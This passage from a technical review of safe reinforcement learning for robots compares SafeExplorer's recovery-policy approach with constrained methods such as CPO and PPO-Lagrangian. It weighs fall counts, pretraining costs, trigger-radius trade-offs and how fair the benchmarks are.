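The figure of 40 is the number of runs that used a recovery policy in the paper's study, which trained the same task repeatedly with different seeds and methods. A laboratory with one robot would rarely do that. It might share a recovery policy among several tasks, which is plausible because the recovery policies learned without a task reward. But the experiments had only one task per robot, and a new task could lead the robot into states where the recovery policy works less well.

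The single-run figures may slightly overstate the reductions, because they count falls only up to the snapshot of the recovery policy that the team used, and pretraining continued after that. Counting falls over the full pretraining runs gives reductions of 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6. The HalfCheetah count is less certain than the others because it comes from an older version of the training code whose rule for ending episodes no longer exists.

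Which ratio matters depends on where pretraining takes place. If the recovery policy learns in a simulator and is then used on the robot, the pretraining falls never happen on the robot, so the training-only ratio matters. If it learns on the robot, the ratio of 2.0 on Ant is a modest reduction given the work of building and training a second controller.

The HalfCheetah ratio is also unstable because its denominator is so small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 148 to 491, and a separate batch of ten seeds with the same settings averaged 33 falls instead of 15, which would make the ratio about 118. Each ratio applies to a method at only one trigger setting. With a wider safe region, falls in another batch decreased by a factor of about 34. On Go1, a region so wide that takeovers almost never happened reduced falls by a factor of only 1.6.

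### Steps and robot time

The equal training budgets in this comparison also exclude pretraining. The next table breaks down SafeExplorer's steps, in millions, and converts the total into the time a physical robot would need. The split between the two policies on Go1 is an estimate, because the detailed logs cover only part of the run.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy in control | 7.4 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
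| Recovery policy in control | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Recovery pretraining | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Total robot time | 180 hours | 153 hours | 72 hours |

Pretraining adds 62.5% to the steps on HalfCheetah and Go1, and 37.5% on Ant. PPO did not get these extra steps, but they alone would probably not have made it competitive on HalfCheetah or Ant. Daneshmand and colleagues doubled the training budget in a separate experiment with wider safe regions. PPO's reward on HalfCheetah rose from 3,277 to 4,129, still below the 4,609 that SafeExplorer had reached with the original budget, and PPO's falls nearly doubled to 10,206. On Ant, PPO did not improve at all. The HalfCheetah comparison is less certain because rewards there vary a lot between seeds.

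SafeExplorer is not yet practical on hardware. The team contrasts its training times with a published result in which a real robot trained for about 20 minutes, and presents its work as a better gradient estimate rather than a hardware method. The step counts also don't include the work of designing a measure of danger, choosing how wide the safe region should become, and setting up recovery training for each robot.

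### Reward lost to a tight trigger

A tight trigger can also lower the final reward. In SAILR's guarantee, this loss grows with the chance that a good policy would have triggered a takeover. Daneshmand and colleagues measured the trade-off by fixing the radius of the safe region at different fractions of its usual final value.

| Radius | Ant reward | Ant falls | Go1 reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
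| 25%, constant | 990 | 4 | 2,852 | 2,010 |
| 50%, constant | 1,322 | 8,233 | 5,409 | 390 |
| 75%, constant | 724 | 17,854 | 5,558 | 813 |
| 100%, constant | 469 | 25,700 | 5,817 | 1,466 |
| Growing during training | 2,698 | 866 | 5,509 | 830 |

On Go1, cutting the constant radius from 100% to 50% reduced the reward by 7% and falls by 73%, which is a good trade-off for almost any physical robot. Cutting it again to 25% halved the reward and led to five times as many falls, so a tighter trigger is not always safer.

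On Ant, the tightest trigger nearly eliminated falls, but its reward of 990 is roughly what the robot earns for staying upright through a 1,000-step episode, so it had learned little besides staying safe. Letting the region grow gave a far better combination of reward and falls than any constant radius. On Go1, a constant radius of 50% earned about as much reward as the growing region, with fewer than half as many falls, so there the growing region mainly spares the designer a search for the right radius.

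### Comparison with constrained methods

The constrained single-policy methods need no recovery policy, pretraining or map of safe states. Daneshmand and colleagues tested two of them, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, each with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. CPO tries to enforce the limit at every update, and PPO-Lagrangian adds a self-tuning penalty for falls to PPO.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah falls | Ant reward | Ant falls | Go1 falls |
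|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2,768 | 17 | 1,153 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,743 | 9 | 1,530 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 3,855 | 15 | 2,698 | 866 | 830 |

Both constrained methods had as few falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, and CPO also did on Ant. In those cases, SafeExplorer's advantage was its higher reward. It had far fewer falls than both methods only on Go1, where it also earned the most reward.

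On HalfCheetah, the constrained methods fell less often than SafeExplorer before reaching an easy target, a reward of 2,400. PPO-Lagrangian reached it in all ten seeds and CPO in nine, each after about one fall. SafeExplorer reached it in nine seeds after about eight falls. For targets above 2,850, no method both succeeded more often and fell less often than SafeExplorer.

The table also leaves out falls during recovery pretraining. If they are all counted against one run, SafeExplorer's totals rise to about 183 falls on HalfCheetah, 18,600 on Ant and 6,300 on Go1. The constrained methods then have far fewer falls on HalfCheetah and Ant, but SafeExplorer still has fewer on Go1. On Ant, at least seven runs would have to share the recovery policy for SafeExplorer to have fewer falls per run than PPO-Lagrangian. Its total would stay above CPO's average however many runs shared the policy, although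 the two are close enough that the difference could be chance.

The constrained methods often exceeded their limit on falls. Both met it on HalfCheetah, but on Ant they averaged 0.10 and 0.33 falls per episode late in training, and on Go1 CPO averaged 0.96, about 19 times its limit. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that poor tuning does not explain the results. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they ran both methods mostly at default settings without tuning them for each robot, and poor tuning can also make a method exceed its limit. However, both methods had the benefit of normalised observations and rewards, which SafeExplorer did not use.

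The team also tried having the constrained methods limit the number of steps outside the safe region instead of the number of falls. On Ant, CPO stayed within this limit but still fell at least 11,000 times, compared with 838 when falls themselves were limited. It could fall often without spending many steps outside the region.

### Who ran the comparisons

SafeExplorer's results are weaker evidence about Recovery RL, because the comparison used an on-policy port of it instead of the original. Daneshmand and colleagues left out the original because it would have changed the optimiser, the reuse of data and the size of the networks all at once. They tuned the port's trigger radius. On HalfCheetah, doubling it gave a reward of 3,544 with 1,557 falls, while on Ant no setting produced a useful policy. The results show how relabelling performs inside PPO, but not how the published algorithm would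 have performed.

Most of the comparisons described so far come from teams testing their own methods, and methods tend to do less well in other teams' tests. Recovery RL performed best in Thananjeyan and colleagues' simulations but did badly on Yang and colleagues' catwalk task. A port of Yang and colleagues' method later increased falls on Ant.

Each reversal could be due to a different robot, a weaker recovery policy or a missing component, or to the extra effort a team puts into tuning its own method. Readers can rarely tell which from the published results.

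*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) took some care to avoid this problem. Its baselines included Recovery RL and three single-policy competitors. All four were run from the Recovery RL team's public code, which removes the risk of a faulty reimplementation, with that team's tuning procedure and five seeds each. But the experiment used the model-free recovery policy, which had done poorly in the block tasks, and the paper was again introducing its own method.

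The EARL benchmark comes closer to a neutral comparison because it fixes the tasks and reset intervals in advance. However, its scores are based on reward, so it doesn't directly penalize an agent for knocking things over while it learns. A comparable benchmark for second policies would also have to fix the pretraining data and count the violations that occurred while collecting it. Otherwise, a method could look safer simply because more of its failures happened before the count began.
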